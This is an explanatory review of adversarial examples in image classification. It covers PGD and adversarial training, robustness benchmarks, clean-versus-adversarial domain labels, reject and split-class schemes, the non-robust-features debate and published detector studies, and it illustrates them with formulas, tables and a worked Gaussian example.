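# Treating adversarial examples as a separate class: domain labels and clean-versus-adversarial classification in robust training

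## What is an adversarial example, and what does a clean-or-adversarial label add to training?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns photographs. For example, a network that correctly recognises a cat in a photograph might output "truck" for the altered version, even though a person still sees the same cat. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, an ordinary network with no defence correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images, but 0.0% after an attacker has altered them.

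The usual defense is to train the network on altered images, giving each one the label of the original image. A smaller group of methods also labels each training image as clean or adversarial. How this second label helps depends on mechanisms that all of these methods share.

An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one score for each of $K$ classes. It predicts the class with the highest score. A loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the true class $y$. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise it.

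The attacker's changes must be limited, since otherwise replacing the image with a photograph of a truck would count as an attack. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. The most common version caps the change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, the standard budget is 8/255, so each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. The attack works because all 3,072 values in the image may change at once. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the standard budget is 4/255. Some work uses the ℓ2 norm instead, which limits the overall size of the change.

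The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its step in essentially this form:

$$\delta_t = \mathrm{proj}_\varepsilon\big(\delta_{t-1} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta_{t-1}),\,y)\big)$$

The attack starts from a small random change $\delta_0$. At each step, it moves every pixel value by a fixed amount $\eta$ in the direction that would raise the loss. The projection then cuts any total change larger than ε back to ε. Training typically uses ten steps of size 2/255, and evaluations use more steps.

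### Adversarial training and the hybrid loss

Adversarial training runs this attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images the procedure makes fresh adversarial examples against the current weights, and then updates the weights to classify those examples correctly. As an optimisation problem it has two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

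In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the worst allowed change to the image. The defender looks for weights that do well even under that change, which is the outer minimization. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses PGD to approximate it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

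In this form the network never trains on a clean image as such. Hybrid adversarial training puts the clean images back. Write $x'$ for the adversarial copy of $x$, and shorten $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ to $L(x, y)$. The hybrid loss is then

$$\alpha\,L(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,L(x',y)$$

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the clean images count. At α = 1 this is ordinary training, and at α = 0 it is the min-max problem above. A popular relative called TRADES keeps the clean term but changes the second one: it penalises the network for giving different outputs on $x$ and $x'$, with a weight β in the role of α.

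Both terms of the hybrid loss use the same class label $y$. The training code generates the perturbed images, so it could label each image as clean or adversarial, but the loss includes no such label.

### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack, and it depends heavily on which attack is used.

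In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as PGD requires. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, but can still succeed by sending many queries and keeping the changes that help, or by building adversarial examples against a different network, which may also fool the target. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence and may use either kind of access.

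*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks that make up AutoAttack, the usual test of robustness. Two are versions of PGD that tune their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other pushes the image towards chosen wrong classes. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is black-box and needs no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. A model trained on one attack's examples can overfit to that attack, as *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes, and testing with several attacks guards against this. AutoAttack's settings are also fixed, so the developers of a defence cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly.

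A claim of robustness covers every perturbation within the budget, so a single successful one refutes it for that image. A failed attack proves very little, because a better attack may exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the strongest attack within the budget gives the tightest bound available. An attack that exceeds the budget falls outside the claim and cannot refute it.

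The gap between a standard attack and a tailored one can be large. Many early defences worked by spoiling the gradients that attackers rely on, through randomness or steps that have no useful derivative. The adversarial examples were still there, and PGD just could not find them. Search that uses only the classifier's outputs does not have this problem, as Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out about their own gradient-free method. The RobustBench list has several cases where extra effort paid off for the attacker:

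- One network with an unusual activation function fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when evaluators restarted two of the component attacks, one of them 30 times.
- A network with a differential-equation block fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when they transferred examples from the simpler model on which its makers had built it.
- An otherwise leading entry that filters its internal features, MeanSparse, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when they replaced the filter with a smooth approximation while computing gradients.

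For this reason the leaderboard ranks models by best known robust accuracy, and the paper that introduced it, *RobustBench*, invites outsiders to submit adaptive evaluations. The caution applies especially to methods that use a clean-or-adversarial label. If a system includes a detector for adversarial inputs, a serious attacker will also target the detector, which standard AutoAttack does not do.

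### What robustness costs, and the current figures

Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks. Compared with networks of the same or a closely related architecture, the robust models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, both at the standard ℓ∞ budgets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and few images of each, they lost 17.5. About half of the matches across the benchmark use a related architecture because no score was available for an ordinarily trained network with the exact one. On CIFAR-10, the exact matches alone give a loss of 7.9 points, so the approximation does not seem to drive the result there.

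The loss is better established than its cause. A common explanation is that adversarial training requires the network to give the same answer throughout the ε-sized neighbourhood of every training image, which forces complicated boundaries wherever two classes lie close together. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, instead suspect the labels, because asking the network to put a clean image and its adversarial copy in the same class may combine two incompatible goals. If they are right, part of the loss comes from how people set up the training problem, and a different labelling could recover it.

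More training data also improves both clean accuracy and robustness. The highest CIFAR-10 scores all come from models trained on synthetic images from a generative model. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), varied the mix of original and generated images for one network. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, the network reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images for every original one, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Changing the weight β in TRADES had a much smaller effect. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by about two points and did not improve robustness in this network.

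The big gain on ImageNet came from real images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained AdvXL, a model with a billion parameters, on about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. The table compares the leading results with ones that use no extra data. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack.

| Test set and budget | Model | Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
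|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | Synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-20, top such entry on RobustBench | None | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 (AdvXL), Wang and colleagues | About 1.3 billion from the web | 83.9% | 71.0% |
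| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, as listed in the AdvXL paper | None | 78.9% | 59.6% |

Whether the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness seems to disappear depends on the baseline. The clean accuracy in the first row is higher than that of the undefended network on RobustBench, but the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%.

Bunzel, writing in July 2026, notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and the best ImageNet entry, a Swin-L with the MeanSparse filter, scores 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust. Differences of two or three points between papers deserve little weight. Reznik and colleagues, for example, report 62.3% under AutoAttack for a robustly trained Swin-L, but they tested it on a sample of 1,000 images, where the sampling error alone is about 1.5 points. Many papers use a mid-sized network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10. For that network,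 the recent add-on defences compared in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) mostly have clean accuracy around 85% and robust accuracy around 50%. Those figures are a fairer comparison for a new training method than the top scores, which are due in large part to model scale.

Perfect robust accuracy is probably unattainable on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, however much computing power is used. They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small study they estimated that people would also score about 90% on AutoAttack images, because the perturbation had changed roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted.

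### The domain label

Suppose PGD makes a perturbed copy of a training image of a cat. The source label is the true class of the original image, "cat". The domain label records whether an image is the original or the perturbed copy. The term comes from work on training across different kinds of data, such as photographs and drawings. The domain label needs no manual annotation during training, because the training procedure can label each copy when it generates it, but the label isn't provided at test time.

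The domain label describes how an image was made, so a perturbed copy is labeled "adversarial" even if it fails to fool the network. Perturbed copies often fail once the network is fairly robust. In the training literature, "adversarial example" commonly covers these failed attempts too.

There are four ways to label the pair:

| Scheme | Original | Perturbed copy | Outputs with ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
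| Source label only | cat | cat | 10 |
| Source label and domain label | cat, clean | cat, adversarial | 10, plus a separate use of the mark |
| Reject class | cat | reject | 11 |
| Split classes | clean-cat | adversarial-cat | 20 |

The first scheme, standard adversarial training, discards the clean-or-adversarial label. The second keeps that label separate from the class label, so the designer can decide which part of the network sees it. The reject scheme discards the original class of an adversarial example, so an altered cat and an altered truck get the same target, and the network need not work out what either picture showed. The splitting scheme combines both labels into a single answer. In *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, Levi and Kontorovich (2024) number the adversarial version of class $k$ as $K + k$, where $K$ is the number of ordinary classes, so subtracting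 $K$ recovers the ordinary class.

The schemes also differ in which mistakes training penalizes. With source labels only, the network is meant to treat a clean cat and an adversarial cat alike, so training does not penalize this. With split classes, training penalizes the network for confusing the two, even though a user who only wants to know the animal would not care. Whether this extra demand helps or hurts is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between clean and robust accuracy.

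A method can use the clean-or-adversarial label in five ways. It can detect adversarial images by training a classifier to output "clean" or "adversarial", so that the system can raise an alarm. It can reject images by giving the main classifier an extra output that means no class is assigned. It can remove the difference between clean and adversarial images from the features, by training the network until a second, smaller network can no longer distinguish the two from the first network's internal representation. It can route clean and adversarial images through separate parameters, such as separate normalisation layers, while they share the rest of the network. Or it can split each class in two, so that the network learns clean cats and adversarial cats as different classes.

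## In what sense do perturbed inputs form a distribution of their own?

A clean-or-adversarial label is only useful if adversarial images have something systematic in common. They need to come from a distribution, meaning a fixed rule for how likely each image is. This is a reasonable idealisation for photographs of cats, because cats and cameras change little from day to day. An attacker chooses the procedure that produces adversarial images, so whether those images form a distribution depends on how much of the procedure stays fixed.

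### One distribution for each attack, network and budget

Let $P$ be the data distribution, which produces clean images $x$ with their classes $y$. Now fix an attack $A$, the weights θ of the network under attack, and a budget ε. Draw a pair from $P$, replace the image with the attack's output, and keep the class. The adversarial distribution is the distribution of the resulting pairs:

$$Q_{A,\theta,\varepsilon} \;=\; \text{distribution of } \big(A_{\theta,\varepsilon}(x,y),\,y\big) \quad\text{where } (x,y)\sim P$$

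With all three subscripts fixed, this is an ordinary distribution. A researcher can draw as many samples from it as needed, and training a classifier to separate it from $P$ is a well-defined problem.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, define one adversarial distribution per class. They argue that it must differ from the training distribution, because otherwise the classifier would get its members right, and they support this with statistical tests on batches of inputs. The argument is sound but limited, because it applies equally to ordinary test photographs that a network misclassifies, and few people would call those a separate kind of image. Their definition also covers all adversarial examples for a class, however the attacker made them. This describes a set of inputs, which becomes a distribution only once something,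 such as a particular attack, determines how often each member occurs.

Another definition makes the dependence on the network explicit. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate adversarial images, describes how Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the adversarial density, up to a constant, as a product:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{tar}})\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}})$$

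The first factor is high where the victim network's loss for the target class is low, and the second is high where $x$ keeps the meaning of the original image. Changing the victim network changes the first factor and therefore the whole distribution.

Changing the attack can change how often perturbed inputs fool other networks, even when the target network and budget stay the same. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked one CIFAR-10 network in two ways with a budget of 8/255. The first attack used PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class. The second added a penalty for fooling ten other networks that had started from different random weights. Both attacks fooled the target about 99% of the time, but examples from the first also fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for examples from the second.

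The distribution of perturbed inputs also depends on the perturbation budget and the network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a perturbation shifts the average output of four retrained copies of the attacked network. If that output barely changes, the example exploits a quirk of one set of weights, and the paper calls it an adversarial bug. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful examples were bugs at a budget of 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, counting any example that shifted the output less than a tenth as far as a real change of class would. For an adversarially trained network, the share at 8/255 was 36.6%.

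Adversarial training changes the network's parameters θ at every step, so it produces a sequence of adversarial distributions $Q_1, Q_2, Q_3, \dots$ By contrast, when a network trains on photographs and drawings, the drawings do not change as it learns. Xie and Yuille (2019) hypothesize in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* that clean and adversarial images come from two domains. The adversarial domain would therefore change as the network learns.

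### The worst case over a set of distributions

Robustness requires more than good performance on one $Q$. Let $\mathcal{U}_\varepsilon(P)$ be the set of all distributions that an attacker can reach from $P$ by moving each image by at most ε while its class stays the same. The loss under the worst of them is

$$\max_{Q\,\in\,\mathcal{U}_\varepsilon(P)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

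The two sides are equal because the attacker maximises the overall loss by maximising the loss on each image separately. The right-hand side is the loss that adversarial training is designed to minimise. PGD finds only one member of the set.

Training against the worst distribution in a set is called distributionally robust optimisation. Optimal transport describes the set geometrically, by measuring the distance between two distributions as how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. If the distance is the largest single move, under the plan that makes that move as small as possible, then $\mathcal{U}_\varepsilon(P)$ is a ball of radius ε around $P$, with moves between classes forbidden. Some versions limit the average move instead. This is a different threat, because the attacker could leave most images alone and change a few by much more than ε.

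Real networks leave a lot of room for attack. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and changed it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class vary along roughly 10 to 20. Some of that spread comes from the random starting points, but across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions of confidently classified images. If such a region fills nearly the whole space, almost any image is close to it, and a single attack samples only a small part of what an attacker could use.

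### A worked example with two classes

We can compute the gap between a fixed attack and a free attacker exactly in a small example. Each input has 100 coordinates with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. Every coordinate has mean +0.02 in the "plus" class and −0.02 in the "minus" class, and the two classes are equally common. A single coordinate is almost useless for telling the classes apart, because the noise is five times as large as the mean. But the sum of all 100 coordinates, $s$, has mean ±2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{100}\times 0.1 = 1$. This sum contains all the information about the class, so the problem is one-dimensional, with clean data centred at +2 and −2.

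The attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.03. The obvious attack on a plus input subtracts 0.03 from every coordinate, which lowers $s$ by 3 and moves the centre of the class from +2 to −1. Adding 0.03 to every coordinate of a minus input moves the centre of that class from −2 to +1, so both classes are centred on the wrong side of zero after the attack.

The best rule for clean data predicts "plus" when $s$ is positive. This sign rule is correct on Φ(2) = 97.7% of clean data and Φ(−1) = 15.9% of data under attack, where Φ(z) is the probability that standard Gaussian noise falls below z.

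Suppose the defender splits each class into a clean and an attacked version. From left to right, the four centres are clean minus (−2), attacked plus (−1), attacked minus (+1) and clean plus (+2). The natural thresholds lie halfway between neighbours, at −1.5, 0 and 1.5. After merging the versions again, the rule answers "plus" if $s$ is above 1.5 or between −1.5 and 0. Its accuracy, the same for both classes by symmetry, is:

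- on clean data, Φ(0.5) + [Φ(−2) − Φ(−3.5)] = 71.4%
- under the fixed attack, [Φ(1) − Φ(−0.5)] + [1 − Φ(2.5)] = 53.9%

So the defender loses 26 points of clean accuracy and gains 38 points against this attack. But the attacker doesn't have to use the full budget. If a clean plus input has $s = 2$, lowering $s$ by 1 moves it among the attacked minus inputs, and the rule labels it "minus". An attacker who can choose any shift between −3 and +3 fails only if the rule labels every reachable value "plus", which requires $s$ above 4.5. Only 0.6% of plus inputs meet that condition.

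| Rule | Clean | Fixed attack | Attacker chooses the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $s$ | 97.7% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Four-way split | 71.4% | 53.9% | 0.6% |
| Always "plus" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row gives the best possible result in the last column. An attacker can shift both classes by 0.02 per coordinate so that their centres meet at zero. The two classes are then identical, so no rule can beat 50%. The split rule beats 50% against the fixed attack only because that attacker has committed to one shift in advance.

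Detection is a different task, and its difficulty depends on whether the detector is given the true class. If it is, the detector only has to separate +2 from −1, and a threshold at 0.5 gives Φ(1.5) = 93.3% accuracy when half of the inputs are attacked. Without the class, it has to separate ±2 from ±1. The best threshold is then close to $|s| = 1.5$, and accuracy falls to about 69%. An attacked plus input looks much like a clean minus input, and telling them apart would require the true class, which the classifier is meant to predict.

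### Which class does a perturbed image belong to?

An attacked plus input at $s = -1$ came from the plus class, but its content suggests the minus class, because 98% of clean inputs with $s = -1$ are minus.

For photographs, researchers normally go by what a person sees, so an altered cat keeps its source label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, accept this as a statement about people but argue that the perturbation can carry real evidence for another class. They call any function $f$ from images to numbers a feature. With two classes coded as $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the class on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

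$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second. The sum $s$ in the worked example is such a feature, because its average agreement with the class is +2 on clean data and −1 under attack.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a more general pair of Gaussian classes, in which the noise differs by direction. An ordinary classifier puts a lot of weight on low-noise directions, where a change that is small by the attacker's measure can be large relative to the noise. In their model, robust training yields the same class means but a noise estimate that is larger and more even across directions, so the classifier relies less on directions that are informative but easily perturbed.

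Their main experiment tests whether real images contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on a standard dataset.
2. For each training image, pick a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule based on the true class.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the classifier outputs the target class.
4. Label the image with the target class. To a person, the new dataset looks like the old one with wrong labels.
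5. Train a new network on it from scratch, and test that network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

If perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. It did much better, both there and on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
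| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The accuracy with fixed targets is lower, but it is better evidence because every visible cat gets the same wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would systematically misclassify real cats, so the network that scored 43.7% must have learned from the perturbations.

### What later work made of the relabelling result

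The random-target figure is partly misleading because PGD can push visible features slightly towards the target. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that a linear classifier using only provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target set. The same method reached 6.8% with the fixed-target set, which is below chance, so leakage doesn't explain the fixed-target result.

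Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned the interpretation of the relabelling result. Wallace trained a network on unmodified images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. In Wallace's account, relabelling is one case of learning from another model's errors, which can pass on what that model has learned, so it is harder to treat the test accuracy as a direct measure of what the perturbations contain.

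The most important qualification is that the result depends on the attack. Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with adversarial examples that fool only one network. A new network trained on them scored 2.5% on the original test set, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD examples. So PGD examples carry features of the target class, but other examples within the same budget carry almost none. Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile direction. Each image is all black or all white, with some pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel, but a network that memorised 10,000 training images failed on almost all test images after changes of 0.01. In a reply published with the comment, the original team agreed that such bugs exist. They said their thesis requires only that some adversarial examples come from real features,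 since fixing the bugs would leave those examples in place.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features help with anything besides supervised classification. They built image sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features, trained networks on them in several ways, and compared the results with training on ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features gave 64.5% of the normal accuracy under supervised training, but 7.4% under contrastive learning, which learns from images without labels. Robust features gave 88.0% and 77.5%, respectively. The non-robust features came from a supervised network, which biases the comparison somewhat in favor of supervised training. Even so, they look more like shortcuts for one kind of training than generally useful properties of the images.

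The central experiment has replicated well. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples made using random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets. With non-transferable examples, the figures were 11.3% and 7.8%. They also applied random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to both kinds of example. The PGD examples kept their target class 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the non-transferable ones went back to their source class.

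Ilyas and colleagues also reported that ordinary training on images containing only robust features produces a robust network, but this claim has held up less well. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a network had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. Non-robust features had reappeared in the new network, so removing them from the training images once is not enough.

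Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five medical datasets and found accuracy above chance on all of them, including 59.2% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%. Adversarial training, which reduces reliance on these features, lowered accuracy on the same slides from 88.6% to 76.1% but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on slides with blur, noise and similar corruptions. Non-robust features are thus real evidence when the test data resemble the training data, but much less reliable otherwise. *Natural Jammers* (2026) adds that they can mislead ordinary networks even on unaltered photographs, including some that robust networks classify better.

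Other recent work looks for the cause inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features. It suggests that they do so because an attack can flip these features and because these features interfere heavily with others. The superposition explanation is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' results, since a feature can be predictive in the data and also badly stored in the network.

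This gives some support to Wang, Liu and colleagues' suspicion that source labels create a conflict in training. A network that has learned a predictive feature from clean images must ignore it on perturbed ones. The conflict is strongest for attacks whose perturbations contain such features, such as PGD, which most adversarial training uses.

### Do adversarial inputs lie in low-density regions?

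In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed that adversarial images lie where the training distribution has low density, so the network has been trained on few examples near them. To test this, they trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images only. This model assigns each image a likelihood by predicting its pixels one after another. They then gave each new image a p-value by ranking its likelihood among those of the training images. If $T$ of the $N$ training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$. Images from four attacks with a budget of 8/255 typically had likelihoods several orders of magnitude below those of clean images, although the PixelCNN's training used no information about the attacks or the classifier.

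The same experiment gives the best reason to doubt that low density explains the errors. Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood, but the classifier still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92% of clean images and 0% of images perturbed by an iterative attack similar to PGD. Low density may accompany an attack, but the direction of the change causes the errors. In theory, attacked inputs don't need to have low density either. In the worked example, the clean density at the centre of an attacked class is still about 62% of the density at the centre of a clean class.

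Song and colleagues turned the idea into a defence that moves each input towards a more likely image nearby before classifying it. They reported that an ordinary network with this defence had 46% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, with perturbations of up to 8/255. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) cut this to 9% with an adaptive attack. That refutes the defence, but not the finding that the original attacks produced images with low likelihood.

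Later studies looked for adversarial images that stay close to the data manifold, the thin surface in image space on which natural images are supposed to lie. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that regular adversarial examples leave this manifold, but also constructed others on it by searching within a generative model. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for approximately on-manifold attacks than for off-manifold ones. Both results depend on how well the generative model approximates the real manifold, which nobody knows exactly. In *AdvFlow*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) used a model of the clean data to build an attack whose images closely follow the clean distribution. Therefore, only some attacks produce images with low density under the clean distribution, and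 an attacker can choose others.

Likelihood can be a misleading measure of whether an input belongs to a distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) shows that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gives higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains how this can happen. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region with a tiny volume can have very high density and still contain almost no probability. Simple images can occupy such a region, and a model may assign them very high likelihoods while almost never generating them. Song and colleagues noted a related weakness in PixelCNN, which readily detects changes that lower an image's likelihood but not changes that raise it.

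Attackers can also target the likelihood itself. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) shows that small changes to an image can sharply lower its likelihood while leaving it looking normal to people. An attacker could therefore make a detector that flags low-likelihood inputs flag harmless-looking images.

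## Can a classifier learn to tell clean inputs from adversarial ones?

If the attack stays fixed, a second classifier can often separate adversarial images from clean ones with over 90% accuracy, even when a person sees no difference. It does much worse when the attacker knows about it and tries to fool both classifiers. Most of the disagreement in this literature is about how hard researchers must try before they can say that such an attack fails.

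### A detector attached to the classifier

One of the earliest detectors comes from Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. They built it in four steps:

1. Train an image classifier on clean images as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Attack the classifier to make one adversarial copy of every training image. The originals and copies form a balanced set, with domain label 0 for clean and 1 for adversarial.
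3. Attach a small convolutional network to one of the classifier's layers, so that its input is the classifier's internal features and not the image itself.
4. Train the small network to output the probability that the image is adversarial, using cross-entropy against the domain label.

Freezing the classifier's weights leaves its predictions unchanged, so its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays at 91.3%. The detector can flag an adversarial input but cannot recover the correct class. Metzen and colleagues had semi-autonomous systems in mind, where a person could take control when an input is flagged.

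They tested the detector on three kinds of attack. The fast gradient sign method takes one large step in the direction that raises the loss. The iterative method takes several small steps and is closely related to PGD. DeepFool repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest class boundary. The test set was half clean and half adversarial, so chance accuracy was 50%. The detector was over 80% accurate for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and over 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. The ℓ∞ budgets for the first two attacks were only 1 to 4 out of 255, well below the standard 8. For those attacks, the detector worked best on a middle layer, where the features are already fairly abstract but still have full spatial resolution.

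Detectors also worked on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with at least 85% accuracy in all but one case. The exception was a detector trained on an iterative attack with a small ℓ2 budget, which did no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget was 78% accurate on the small-budget images, so the weaker perturbations were detectable even though training on them had failed to produce a working detector.

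Detectors trained on one attack did not always work on others. Detectors trained on small perturbations generally worked on larger ones from the same attack, but not the other way round. On the ImageNet classes, a detector trained on the fast gradient sign method was 89% accurate against that attack and 61% accurate against the ℓ2 version of DeepFool. One trained on the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool was 81% to 91% accurate against all five attacks. This apparent advantage of training on DeepFool did not hold on CIFAR-10, where detectors trained on it transferred poorly.

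### Training against attacks on the detector

All of these attacks ignored the detector. Metzen and colleagues next considered an attacker who has the weights of both networks and raises a weighted sum of their losses:

$$(1-\sigma)\,L_{\text{cls}}(x,y) \;+\; \sigma\,L_{\text{det}}(x,\text{adversarial})$$

The first term rewards a wrong class and the second rewards the output "clean". The weight σ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the attack favors fooling the detector. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the attacker could fool both networks at once, bringing the detector's accuracy close to chance while keeping the classifier's below 30%.

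Their remedy is to train the detector adversarially. For each batch, the procedure attacks each image with probability one half, using the current detector and a random σ, and then updates the detector on the resulting batch. Training converged in practice, though this was not guaranteed because the attacks change as the detector does. The resulting detector was over 70% accurate for every σ they tried.

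This is an improvement, but 70% accuracy is still weak on a balanced set, where guessing gives 50%. The test also used a perturbation budget of just 1/255 and the same attack method as training.

### A separate network and an extra class

A detector can also work directly on the image. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained an ordinary two-class network to separate clean images from adversarial ones. It was over 99% accurate on CIFAR-10, MNIST's handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers.

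Their follow-up tests showed how narrow this success was. They trained a CIFAR-10 detector on examples from the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (close to the standard 8/255), on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The detector caught 99.97% of new examples at that budget and all of them at larger ones, but only 0.3% at a budget of 0.01. A detector trained on this method also failed against a saliency-map attack, which changes a few influential pixels, and vice versa. Training on both attacks fixed this only for those two attacks.

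Gong and colleagues also attacked the detector. They took images that already fooled the classifier and perturbed them again to fool the detector, which still caught nearly all of them. They concluded that adversarial images are hard to disguise. But both perturbations came from the same family of simple gradient attacks, so a stronger attack might still have fooled the detector.

Grosse and colleagues built the detector into the classifier. They trained a model on clean data, attacked it, then trained a new model with one extra output, an outlier class, for all adversarial examples. Each batch was two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial. The outlier class is an early example of a reject class, and later versions use different training losses.

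They then made fresh adversarial examples against the new model. On MNIST, it assigned 99.9% of fast-gradient examples and 83.8% of saliency-map examples to the outlier class. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the model assigned about 0.5% of clean digits to the outlier class.

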